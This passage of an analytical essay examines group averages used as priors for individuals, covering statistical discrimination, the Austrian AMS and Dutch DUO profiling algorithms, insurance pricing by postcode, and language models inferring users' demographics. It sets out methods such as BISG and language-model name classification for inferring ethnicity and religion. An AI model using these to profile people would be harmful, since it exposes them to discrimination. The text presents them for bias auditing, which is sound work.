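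National culture can be real even if differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation in people's values. Schwartz proposed treating it as a system of norms that underlies and justifies how a society functions, without assuming that its members share those values. On this view, a country's score might help explain why its schools or courts work as they do, but, as Hofstede warned, it would not describe an individual person.

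The same problem arises in machine ethics. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million answers to dilemmas in which a self-driving car must sacrifice one set of characters to save another. They estimated how strongly respondents in each of 130 countries favoured, for example, the young over the old. They grouped countries with similar averages into three clusters, named Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two.

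This is evidence that average answers differ systematically between countries, at least among people who chose to visit the website. But the clusters group countries, not individual people. Suppose respondents save the younger character in 75% of their answers in one cluster and in 60% in another. If both clusters have the same number of answers, cluster membership accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the answers, and the majority choice is the same in both.

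An average of 60% can also describe two different populations. Everyone might save the younger character in six dilemmas out of ten, or six people in ten might always do so and the other four never. A machine that assumed each user saves the younger character 60% of the time would be right about everyone in the first population and wrong about everyone in the second.

### The case for starting from the average

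The best argument for using a group average anyway is that a decision-maker often has to guess, and a little information is better than none. If a lender knows only an applicant's district, the district's average is the guess with the smallest average squared error.

The economist Edmund Phelps built this reasoning into a model of hiring in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). An employer wants to know each applicant's ability but sees only a test score, which equals ability plus random error. The employer also knows the average ability in the applicant's group. The best estimate mixes the two:

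$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{score}+(1-w)\times\text{group average},\qquad w=\frac{\text{within-group variance}}{\text{within-group variance}+\text{noise variance}} .$$

Suppose two groups have average abilities of 50 and 40, and that the noise variance of the test equals the variance of ability within each group. Then $w$ is one half. If one applicant from each group scores 60, their estimated abilities are 55 and 50. The employer therefore offers the second applicant a lower wage for the same score, even though the employer dislikes neither group and makes no statistical mistake.

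Phelps's model also predicts unequal treatment of groups with the same average. If the test is noisier for one group, perhaps because its members take it in their second language, the employer gives their scores less weight. The employer then underestimates strong applicants from that group and overestimates weak ones.

Partial pooling extends the formula to a person with several observations on record. The average of $n$ observations has only $1/n$ of the noise variance of one, so the weight on the person's own record becomes

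$$w=\frac{n}{n+\dfrac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{within-group variance}}} .$$

When the two variances are equal, the record gets 50% of the weight after one observation and 90% after nine. If each of the two applicants took nine tests and averaged 60, their estimates would be 59 and 58. The ten-point gap between their groups would then separate their estimates by one point instead of five. The record also gets more weight when members of the group differ more from one another.

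Rare yes-or-no events are noisier, which helps the lender's case. Suppose the default risks of the district's residents average 12%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The within-group variance is then 0.01 and the noise variance about 0.096. One repaid loan gets a weight of only 9% and lowers a resident's estimated risk from 12% to 10.9%. The record would need about 86 loans to reach a weight of 90%, and few people borrow that often. To learn more about a resident, a lender should therefore look at income and debts rather than wait for a long loan history.

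### Predicting what one reader finds toxic

Two studies of language models tested how much information a person's demographic group adds to their individual record. Companies train software to detect insults and threats using example texts labelled by people called annotators. Annotators often disagree, and their average judgements differ between some groups, so a developer might expect an annotator's age or gender to help predict their labels.

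In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 annotators in the United States. Their basic model had a shared component that processed the text and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to these layers at random.

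Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions. For women, for example, the prediction score was 62.23 out of 100 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. This is unsurprising under partial pooling, because each annotator had supplied about 22 ratings. If noise and within-group variance were equal, a person's own record should get about 96% of the weight.

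Group information should help most with people who have no record, and the follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, tested that case. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Some versions received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, some an identification number, and some both.

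When the model had seen other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions. The identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. When the test included only new annotators, demographics gave a negligible gain over the text alone.

The improvement for familiar annotators had little to do with groups. It was largest for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, while people with common combinations saw no consistent gain. The model had apparently used rare combinations to identify individual annotators and apply what it had learned about how each of them rated texts.

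Group averages may still help in some cases. Orlikowski and colleagues point to work by Eve Fleisig and others in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did. Groups may also matter more when a text is about them, since other researchers have found that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic. Because all the annotators in both studies lived in the United States, neither study tested whether knowing a person's country would help. According to the 2023 paper itself, group attributes can serve as "base rates or priors".

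### When the average is an error and when it is a defensible prior

A prior is the estimate someone holds before seeing evidence about a particular case. A group average is a defensible prior if it comes from people who resemble the applicant in every respect the decision-maker knows about, if better information is unavailable or not worth getting, and if the decision-maker gives the average less weight as evidence about the applicant comes in.

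The lender can calculate whether asking about income is worth the cost. Suppose 80% of applicants in the district have steady pay and default at a rate of 5%, while the other 20% default at a rate of 40%, which gives the district's overall rate of 12%. If the lender asks about income and lends only to applicants with steady pay, it makes €45 on each of 80 loans, or €3,600 per 100 applicants. Refusing everyone earns nothing. Asking is therefore more profitable than refusing the whole district if it costs less than €36 per applicant, and in that case a blanket refusal is a mistake even commercially.

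The choice of group matters too, because everyone belongs to many. The man whom Svea Ekonomi refused was male, spoke Finnish, lived in a rural area and had no payment default. Each of these groups has its own default rate. The most informative prior would come from people who share all these traits. Further facts may make the place irrelevant. If steady earners in the district default at the same rate as steady earners elsewhere, an applicant's address tells the lender nothing more once it knows he has a steady income.

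It is a mistake to rely on the group average while ignoring better information already at hand, or to give the average the same weight however much is known about the person. It is also a mistake to use an average from a different population, for instance by applying the answers of IBM employees around 1970 to a chatbot user today. Cut-offs need particular care because a difference of one percentage point can mean a yes for one person and a no for another. Whether even a correct estimate can wrong the person is a separate, moral question.

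### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use group averages nationwide. From 2016 it developed a scoring system called AMAS, which its advisers would have had to use from January 2021. According to a judgment of Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the inputs were age group, sex, country group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell of unemployment. The inputs did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

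The score was a person's estimated chance of finding work, and it was used to sort people into three groups, as *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes. Group A had a chance above 66% of working for at least three of the next seven months. Group C had a chance below 25% of working for at least six of the next 24 months. Everyone else was in group B, which would get the most support because the AMS believed that expensive programmes did little for the other two groups. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, group C would still have had access to 90–95% of the support measures, but not to expensive specialist training.

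The AMS published an illustrative formula in which being a woman had a coefficient of −0.14. Citizenship of a country outside the EU also lowered the score, and care duties counted only for women. The formula is a logistic regression, so a coefficient of −0.14 multiplies the odds of finding work by about 0.87. A man with a 67% chance of finding work would be in group A, while a woman with the same profile would have a 64% chance and be in group B, where she would get more help. Near the lower cut-off, the same coefficient would lower a woman's chance from 26% to 23% and move her into group C, where she would get less help.

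The place parameter worked in a similar way. The system put each local employment office into one of five categories, based on how many people registered as unemployed there and how many left for a job, and gave everyone registered at an office that office's category. Allhutter and colleagues warn that the parameter could become a proxy for disadvantaged groups, such as ethnic minorities, who live in the area.

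The AMS told its critics that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market, which may be true of average chances. But the formula did not give group membership less weight as a person's record grew. The −0.14 applied in full both to a woman who had worked steadily for four years and to one who had hardly worked, although the AMS had separate models for people with incomplete records.

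The first test of the model on real individuals was discouraging. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, reconstructed the version for young adults and applied it to data on 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna, keeping 30% for the evaluation. The model classified 67% correctly. Only half of those it placed in group A found work by the official definition, compared with 73% in the AMS's documentation.

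The published error rates imply that about a third of the test group found work, so predicting that nobody would find work would have been about as accurate as the model. The scores still contained some information. In about 65% of random pairings of a person who found work with one who did not, the person who found work had the higher score. That is close to the 64% expected for two groups whose averages are half a standard deviation apart.

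The model for young adults was also more likely to put women than men in group A, including women who then failed to find work and so might have missed out on support. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the −0.14 in the main formula. The test covered few people, all of them young and in one city, and some may have found work because the AMS had helped them. It can't show how well the system would have worked for a 50-year-old in Tyrol.

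The legal dispute lasted five years and was mostly about data protection. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside in December 2023 and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), and left the authority only an extraordinary appeal.

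The court relied on the advisers, who had to interview each job seeker and could correct the score. PPC Land quotes the court as saying that they were "authorized or even obliged" to deviate from it. In partial pooling terms, the score was the prior and the adviser was supposed to add personal evidence. The authority doubted this would happen and cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation. The court saw no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive.

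The AMS won in court too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had deleted everything connected with it in autumn 2020, including almost all of the roughly €2.5 million worth of development work. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that the service would not revive AMAS, and that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then.

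## How location, language and names stand in for ethnicity and religion

The Austrian formula explicitly included sex and citizenship. Lenders and insurers usually leave ethnicity and religion out of their scores, and many never record either. But they record names, addresses and languages, which reveal a good deal about both.

An address helps predict a person's ethnicity because people of the same ethnicity often live near one another. New arrivals tend to settle where relatives or earlier migrants can help them find a flat and a job, and low incomes or prejudiced landlords can keep their children in the same districts. Surnames pass down through families, so they often give a clue to where someone's ancestors lived. Parents often choose first names from their own religious or national tradition.

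The strength of these clues varies. Black and white Americans share many surnames, such as Johnson and Brown, so these names are weak evidence of race. Language can distinguish people on the same street, such as Finnish and Swedish speakers in Helsinki, but it is little help in identifying religion in Lebanon, where most Muslims and Christians speak Arabic.

### Combining a surname with an address

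Two weak clues can add up to a strong one. The standard American way of combining them is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers and lenders use when their records lack race, often to check whether some groups fare worse than others. It starts from the Census Bureau's figures on the race of people with each surname and adjusts them for where the person lives. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* gives the formula, here with slightly different letters:

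$$P(r\mid s,a)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(a\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(a\mid r')} .$$

Here $P(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to group $r$, and $P(a\mid r)$ is the share of that whole group who live in area $a$. The sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B. Of the people with a certain surname, 30% belong to A and 70% to B. The area is home to 4% of all members of A in the country and to 0.5% of all members of B. The chance that a resident with this surname belongs to A is then

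$$\frac{0.3\times0.04}{0.3\times0.04+0.7\times0.005}=\frac{0.012}{0.0155}\approx 0.77 .$$

If A makes up 10% of the country's population, 47% of the area's residents belong to A, so someone who knew only the address would guess B, as would someone who knew only the surname. But each clue alone raises the chance of A well above 10%, and together they raise it to 77%. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), BISG gives a person named Diaz in ZIP code 90403 an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white.

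The 77% is itself a group statistic. Of every 100 people with that surname in that area, about 23 belong to B. A system that treated all 100 as members of A would commit the ecological fallacy, in the broad sense, and misclassify those 23.

### How often the method is wrong, and about whom

Florida and North Carolina ask voters for their race when they register, so researchers can compare BISG's guesses with the voters' own answers. Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, did this with the 2018 registers, using a version of BISG that also uses party registration. They assigned each voter to the group with the highest probability, which was wrong for about 15% of voters in each state. Calling everybody white would have been wrong for 35% in Florida and 29% in North Carolina.

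| Voters who describe themselves as | Misclassified in Florida | Misclassified in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| white | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |

The method also made the opposite error, and about one in five of the people it labelled Black were not. It labelled only 2.9% of Florida's other voters as Black, but those voters far outnumber Black voters.

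The errors also depend on the neighbourhood, and BISG works best where segregation is strongest. In census tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, it misclassified about half of Black voters, and in the richest tracts it misclassified nearly all of them. Argyle and Barber explain that with a surname like Johnson, the method has to rely on the address, and a Black family in a rich suburb usually has white neighbours.

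BISG is more informative than these error rates make it look. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups, so if you pick one Black and one non-Black person at random, BISG gives the Black person the higher probability of being Black about 93% of the time. A Black resident of a white suburb might get a probability of 30%, which is too low to be labeled Black but higher than most white people get. A pricing model can use such small differences in probability without needing labels.

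BISG assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) shows that this is false and that the resulting errors go in a consistent direction within subpopulations. Vietnamese and Indian surnames, for example, both count as Asian, but families of Vietnamese and Indian origin often live in different places.

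Marriage causes another problem, because a woman who takes her husband's surname may take one typical of his race rather than hers. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) calculates how much this biases the estimated average outcome for women of one race. The bias is the product of three things: how common such surnames are among these women, how much less likely the method is to recognise the race of those who have them, and how much their outcomes differ from those of other women of their race.

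Newer methods make fewer errors. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked language models to infer people's ethnicity from their names and counties. In a Florida sample with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified 83.8% correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. For Black voters, the figures were 81.7% and 48.8%.

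Much of the gain came from first names, which standard BISG ignores. When Dasanaike withheld them from another model, GPT-4o, its accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. Withholding the county lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. A company that deletes addresses to avoid a proxy for ethnicity may therefore achieve little if it keeps full names.

### Signs of religion

The US census does not ask about religion, so BISG has no religious categories. Names can still reveal a person's religion. Lebanon's electoral roll records each voter's religious sect, and Dasanaike used the roll to test language models on 3,500 voters, 500 from each of seven sects. Gemini 3 Flash identified the correct sect for 64.3% of them, compared with 14% for random guessing.

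Its accuracy varied widely between sects. It recognised 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, 86% of Shia, 77% each of Maronites and Sunnis, 55% of Druze and 45% of Roman Orthodox. It recognised only 12% of Roman Catholics, slightly worse than chance. Dasanaike suggests that Roman Catholic names overlap with those of other Christian sects. Shia names often include religious markers such as Hussein and Ali.

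When Gemini inferred religion from a sample of 500 names in India, the resulting shares of Hindus and Muslims came within half a percentage point of the census. As Dasanaike notes, matching totals don't show that Gemini classified the individuals correctly.

Shopping can also indicate religion, for instance through purchases of halal or kosher food. Suppose that 5% of a hypothetical supermarket's customers are Muslim, and that in a given month 80% of them buy halal-labelled meat, as do 4% of other customers. Out of 1,000 customers, 40 Muslims and 38 others then buy it, so a buyer has a 51% chance of being Muslim. The same difficulty arises with any small minority, because other customers are so numerous that they can make up half of a product's buyers even if they seldom buy it.

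A second clue can remove much of this doubt. If phone location data places half of the Muslim buyers and 2% of the others at a mosque's address most Friday lunchtimes, then 20 Muslims and about one other person fit both descriptions. The system could still mistake the mosque's electrician or a regular at the café next door for a Muslim. It also misses the 20 Muslim buyers who don't go most Fridays. Purchases and visits are evidence of what people do, and someone can belong to a religion without practising it.

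Religious holidays affect people's spending, their requests for leave and the hours they are willing to work. Eid falls about eleven days earlier each year in the Gregorian calendar, so several years of bank records can separate spending before Eid from spending before the school holidays. A hiring system that gives points for being available on Saturdays will tend to give lower scores to observant Jews and Seventh-day Adventists. But the employer may need staff on Saturdays, so the input can be relevant to the job and also correlate with religion.

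### What happens when a model leaves ethnicity out

A company doesn't have to run BISG, or want to know anyone's ethnicity, for its model to use the same information. Suppose an insurer wants to predict yearly claims $y$. Let $z$ be 1 for customers in a certain postcode and 0 for everyone else, and let $e$ be 1 for members of an ethnic minority and 0 for everyone else. The true relation is

$$y = b\,z + g\,e + u .$$

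Here $b$ is the effect of living in the postcode, $g$ is the difference in claims that goes with ethnicity, and $u$ is everything else, which is unrelated to both. The insurer leaves out $e$ and fits a straight line to $y$ and $z$ alone. The slope of that line is $\operatorname{Cov}(z,y)/\operatorname{Var}(z)$, and substituting the true relation for $y$ gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(z)} = b + g\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,e)}{\operatorname{Var}(z)} .$$

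So the coefficient on the postcode includes part of the effect of ethnicity, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. When $z$ is a yes-or-no variable, the last fraction is the minority's share of customers inside the postcode minus its share outside.

Suppose the postcode itself has no effect on claims ($b=0$), but members of the minority claim €80 a year more on average. Half the insurer's customers live in the postcode. The minority makes up 60% of customers there and 10% elsewhere. The coefficient on the postcode is then 80 × (0.6 − 0.1) = €40, even though moving house would not change anyone's claims.

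| Customer | Extra claims to expect | Extra charge without ethnicity in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, in the postcode | €80 | €48 |
| Majority, in the postcode | €0 | €48 |
| Minority, elsewhere | €80 | €8 |
| Majority, elsewhere | €0 | €8 |

On average, minority customers now pay about €22 more than majority customers, instead of the €80 more they would pay if the insurer openly priced by ethnicity. Majority residents of the postcode each pay €48 for claims that only their minority neighbours make.

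In this example, the fraction of the gap that remains equals the share of the variance in ethnicity that the model's inputs can predict, which is 27% for the postcode alone. If adding first names, surnames and language raised that share to 80%, the gap would grow to €64. The methods that improve on BISG show how much such inputs can reveal about ethnicity.

The number $g$ includes the effects of anything that goes with ethnicity that the insurer has not measured, such as longer commutes or streets without garages, so it doesn't show that ethnicity causes claims. If the insurer measured these things and added them to the model, $g$ would shrink, and so would the part that the postcode absorbs.

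Sargeant and Magnusson likewise warn that deleting a protected characteristic can make a model less accurate without removing the disparity. They distinguish ordinary correlates from exact proxies, which match a protected characteristic perfectly. In British case law, for example, pregnancy is an exact proxy for female sex. Names and postcodes are rarely close to exact proxies.

### Why learning systems find proxies

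In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that machine learning turns this statistical nuisance into a general problem for discrimination law. Like some other authors, they define proxy discrimination narrowly, as a neutral practice that harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that harm. The classic case is redlining, in which American banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black districts, which was useful to them because it kept Black customers away.

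The link can also be useful to a firm that has no such aim. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns to improve African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more are Black, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race.

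A learning system comes to use proxies without anyone choosing them. The developer gives it past cases with known outcomes, and it adjusts its formula to reduce its prediction errors, regardless of which inputs ought to matter. If a forbidden trait helps to predict the outcome, any combination of permitted inputs that carries information about the trait will also reduce the errors, so the system gives that combination weight. If the developer deletes the most obvious proxy, the next best one gains weight. More data usually makes the substitute better. Prince and Schwarcz describe such systems as "seeking out" proxies, though the process requires no intention.

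They call this inevitable only when the forbidden trait predicts the outcome in a way that no other available data captures more directly. The clearest example is the gene for Huntington's disease, which causes the illness that a health or life insurer wants to predict. A model barred from using the genetic test will instead give weight to family history or to visits to a support group's website.

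Sex is a less permanent proxy in predicting car accidents. Young women drive more carefully than young men on average, and care is hard to measure, so sex and its proxies help to predict claims. Once devices in cars record sudden braking, they may no longer be needed. Similarly, unless an employer that wants tall workers asks applicants for their height, its model may use the films they watch to infer their sex, and so their height.

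Ethnicity is more like the last two examples than like Huntington's disease. It doesn't itself make anyone default or crash, so better data on income or driving should weaken its proxies. How much they weaken depends on whether the company collects that data and whether the data covers everything that correlates with ethnicity. Prince and Schwarcz argue from how the systems work, not from an experiment, so they don't estimate the size of the effect. In the worked example, the size depended on $g$ and on how well the other inputs predicted ethnicity.

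### Causes that belong to the place

The formula also clarifies how a flood insurer differs from a university that selects by postcode. For the insurer, $b$ is large and $g$ is zero, so adding ethnicity to the model would leave the postcode coefficient unchanged. For the university, $b$ is zero, and adding ethnicity, income and schooling would shrink the postcode coefficient towards zero.

Many inputs fall between these two. Suppose the coefficient on a postcode is €100 and drops to €60 when an analyst adds ethnicity. Then €60 may come from the place, such as its rate of car theft, and €40 from ethnicity or something correlated with it. The €60 could also include the effect of unmeasured facts about the residents.

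An input can pass this test and still disadvantage a minority, as the supermarket's ten-kilometre delivery limit did. Prince and Schwarcz would not call the limit proxy discrimination, because it is equally useful to the supermarket regardless of who lives beyond it.

### Car insurance and minority districts

The risk of insuring a driver depends partly on local theft and traffic and partly on how carefully the person drives. In 2017 the American news organisation ProPublica, working with Consumer Reports, compared premiums with average payouts in four states. It reported that some insurers charged up to 30% more in mostly minority zip codes than in whiter ones where accidents cost about the same.

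The British charity Citizens Advice then began a similar investigation, and in 2022 it published an analysis of 18,000 car insurance costs reported by people who came to it for help with debt. People of colour reported paying £250 a year more than white people on average, according to Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market*. The charity also requested 649 quotes as a mystery shopper, using six invented customers and eight postcodes and keeping most other details the same, including the car, the job and the no-claims history. Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'* reports that quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where ethnic minorities made up more than half the population. The charity said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference.

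The quotes are good evidence that an address can change the price for an otherwise similar customer. But they cover only eight postcodes, and the charity had no data on claims. In its 2024 update, the charity estimated the gap at £307 among 20,495 debt clients, after adjusting for gender, age, income and disability but not for claims or location.

The Association of British Insurers answered that "insurers never use ethnicity as a factor", according to Insurance Age's *Experts respond to “disturbing” motor insurance ethnicity penalty report*. Insurers also told their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that they don't collect data on ethnicity. Both statements can be true even when postcode partly stands in for ethnicity, as it does in the worked example.

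In December 2025 the FCA published a much larger analysis by its own staff, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues used 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. They matched each postcode to a census area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents and looked up the share from ethnic minorities. They then used a regression to compare premiums while holding constant the insurer's expected claims for each policy, the customer's age group, whether the area was urban or rural, and several policy features.

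| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Before these adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300, close to what Citizens Advice had found, but the regulator and the charity disagree about the explanation. Barakov and colleagues attribute most of it to higher expected claims. They can't say what causes the remaining £28, but suggest operating costs or extra caution by insurers that have little data on an area.

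Insurers calculate expected claims with their own models, which include facts about the area. If those models overstated the risk in minority districts, a regression that controls for expected claims would count the error as a real difference in risk. Barakov and colleagues checked this by comparing expected claims with the money insurers actually paid out. The gap was fairly constant across areas, except in the tenth of areas with the highest minority shares, where it was slightly larger. When they left out policies with no recorded payout, actual costs rose faster than expected costs as the minority share increased. This is some evidence that insurers do not overstate the risk. But 53% of the payout figures were missing or zero, so they could not run the regression on actual claims.

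The analysis also compares areas, because nobody had recorded the customers' ethnicity. It can't show whether a Black driver in Luton pays more than a white neighbour with the same car and record. Both may pay the same high price because of their address.

It also doesn't show why claims are higher. Barakov and colleagues give the example of crime, which is more common in cities, where people from ethnic minorities are more likely to live. A higher price for the risk of theft would reflect the place itself. But if claims are higher because of something about the residents that the insurer hasn't measured, the postcode is standing in for that characteristic. To separate these explanations, an analyst would have to add ethnicity to the insurers' models, and the insurers don't have that data.

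### Dutch student grants

In the Netherlands, investigators did get data on origin. Students could receive a larger grant if they lived away from their parents, and the education agency DUO checked for students who claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023 it ranked them with a simple risk score. Students got more points if they were in vocational education, were young, or had a registered address close to their parents'. The checks affected more than 350,000 students, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

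The score did not include origin. For Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the Dutch statistics office linked DUO's files to its own records of where students and their parents were born. It supplied totals for groups, including all 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014. Of these, 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning they or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

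These students were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score, partly because of how far they lived from their parents. More than 40% of the students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, but not at the same address, had a non-European background, compared with 11% of those who lived 50 kilometres away or more. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that students with a non-European background tend to stay closer to their parents when they move out.

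Education was an even stronger proxy. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of students at the two lowest levels of vocational education and 13% of university students. Age partly offset the effect of the other two criteria, because these students were older on average and the score treated older students as less risky. Among students at the lowest vocational levels, distance hardly mattered as a proxy, since the non-European share was 57.5% close to home and 53.5% far away.

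The largest disparity arose when DUO's staff chose by hand whom to check from the algorithm's ranked lists. They were 6.2 times as likely to choose a student with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Among students the algorithm had rated high-risk, the ratio was 5.5. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials. It points to the working instructions, which, for example, exempted student houses from visits and treated registration with relatives as a reason for a visit.

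In 2019 students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high score. The score needed the parents' address, and DUO didn't have one for many students who had themselves migrated, so it put them in an "unknown" category. But Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were over-represented among the high scores, and staff chose students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

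DUO could cite the results of its visits in its defence. Its staff selected 2,810 students in 2014, and the counts imply that DUO established misuse for about 60% of those with a non-European background and about 16% of the rest. But the students were not selected at random, and Algorithm Audit could not check whether the visits were fair. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that inspectors made many mistakes and that students won one in four of the court cases. Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a visit that found no misuse.

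Distance may predict this kind of fraud among students of any origin, since a student who actually lives at home might find it easiest to register with an aunt nearby. If so, distance would not be purely a proxy for origin. Algorithm Audit could not establish whether misuse was more common in one group than another, because the random sample DUO checked was too small.

DUO said the disparity was an unintended effect of how it had set up the process, according to NL Times. The government apologised, and in November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that the algorithm had broken data protection law. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, had already stopped the risk profiles and told DUO to check students at random. Enough random checks could show whether students who live near their parents misuse the grant more often than other students of the same origin.

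## What language models do when they infer a user's country or culture

A user's name, dialect or favourite food can change a chatbot's answer, and so can anything the service has stored from earlier conversations. When the model's input contains such a cue, its internal calculations can link the cue with a group, which makes words that go with that group more likely in the reply.

### From a cue to a changed answer

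Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, infer a user's group from a conversation. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, in which a simulated user asked for advice over six rounds. Only some users said which group they belonged to. Users talked about either neutral things, such as bread, or things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asians.

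To find out what a model had inferred, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers which group it has linked with the user. When users said nothing about their race but talked about stereotypically Asian things, the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations for Gemma, compared with 7.4% when they talked about neutral things. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

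When users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", the story featured Korean street food and K-pop. An auditor who only asks a model what it has inferred would miss most of these inferences.

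Stating an identity did not always prevent a wrong inference. When white users talked about things associated with another group, the probe on Gemma picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The researchers largely corrected such errors by adjusting the model's internal numbers towards the stated identity. For users who had stated nothing, adjusting the numbers towards "no information" made the model mention the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions.

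A user's wording can also change a model's answer without the model first inferring the user's background. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that OLMo 2 never classified users as Black when they wrote in African American English, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models in the study. OLMo 2 was apparently responding to the wording itself, so preventing it from inferring race would not have removed the difference.

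### Why the answer describes a typical member

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons why this makes models portray groups poorly. One is that text rarely records who wrote it. A blind woman writing about immigration has little reason to mention her eyesight, so the words "blind person" mostly appear in text about blind people, much of it by people who can see. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, one answer dwelt on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

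The other reason is that training rewards likely text. Suppose 70% of the passages about family life in a country describe obedient children and 30% describe rebellious ones. A model that always chooses the more likely continuation will write about obedient children every time.

This second argument needs a qualification, because cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong predictions in training, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A perfectly trained model that drew its answers at random from those probabilities would therefore write about rebellious children 30% of the time. The minority shrinks or disappears when the software gives extra weight to the most likely words, or when later training makes the answers more uniform. Wang and colleagues suspect that later training had this effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even an exact copy of the frequencies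 would reflect which families people write about rather than how families live.

The researchers compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each question and identity, they collected 100 free-text answers from people and 100 from each model. The models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as the human ones.

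On questions about personal experience and politics, the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision were also closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members of those groups wrote. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but differences remained.

### Changing only the cue

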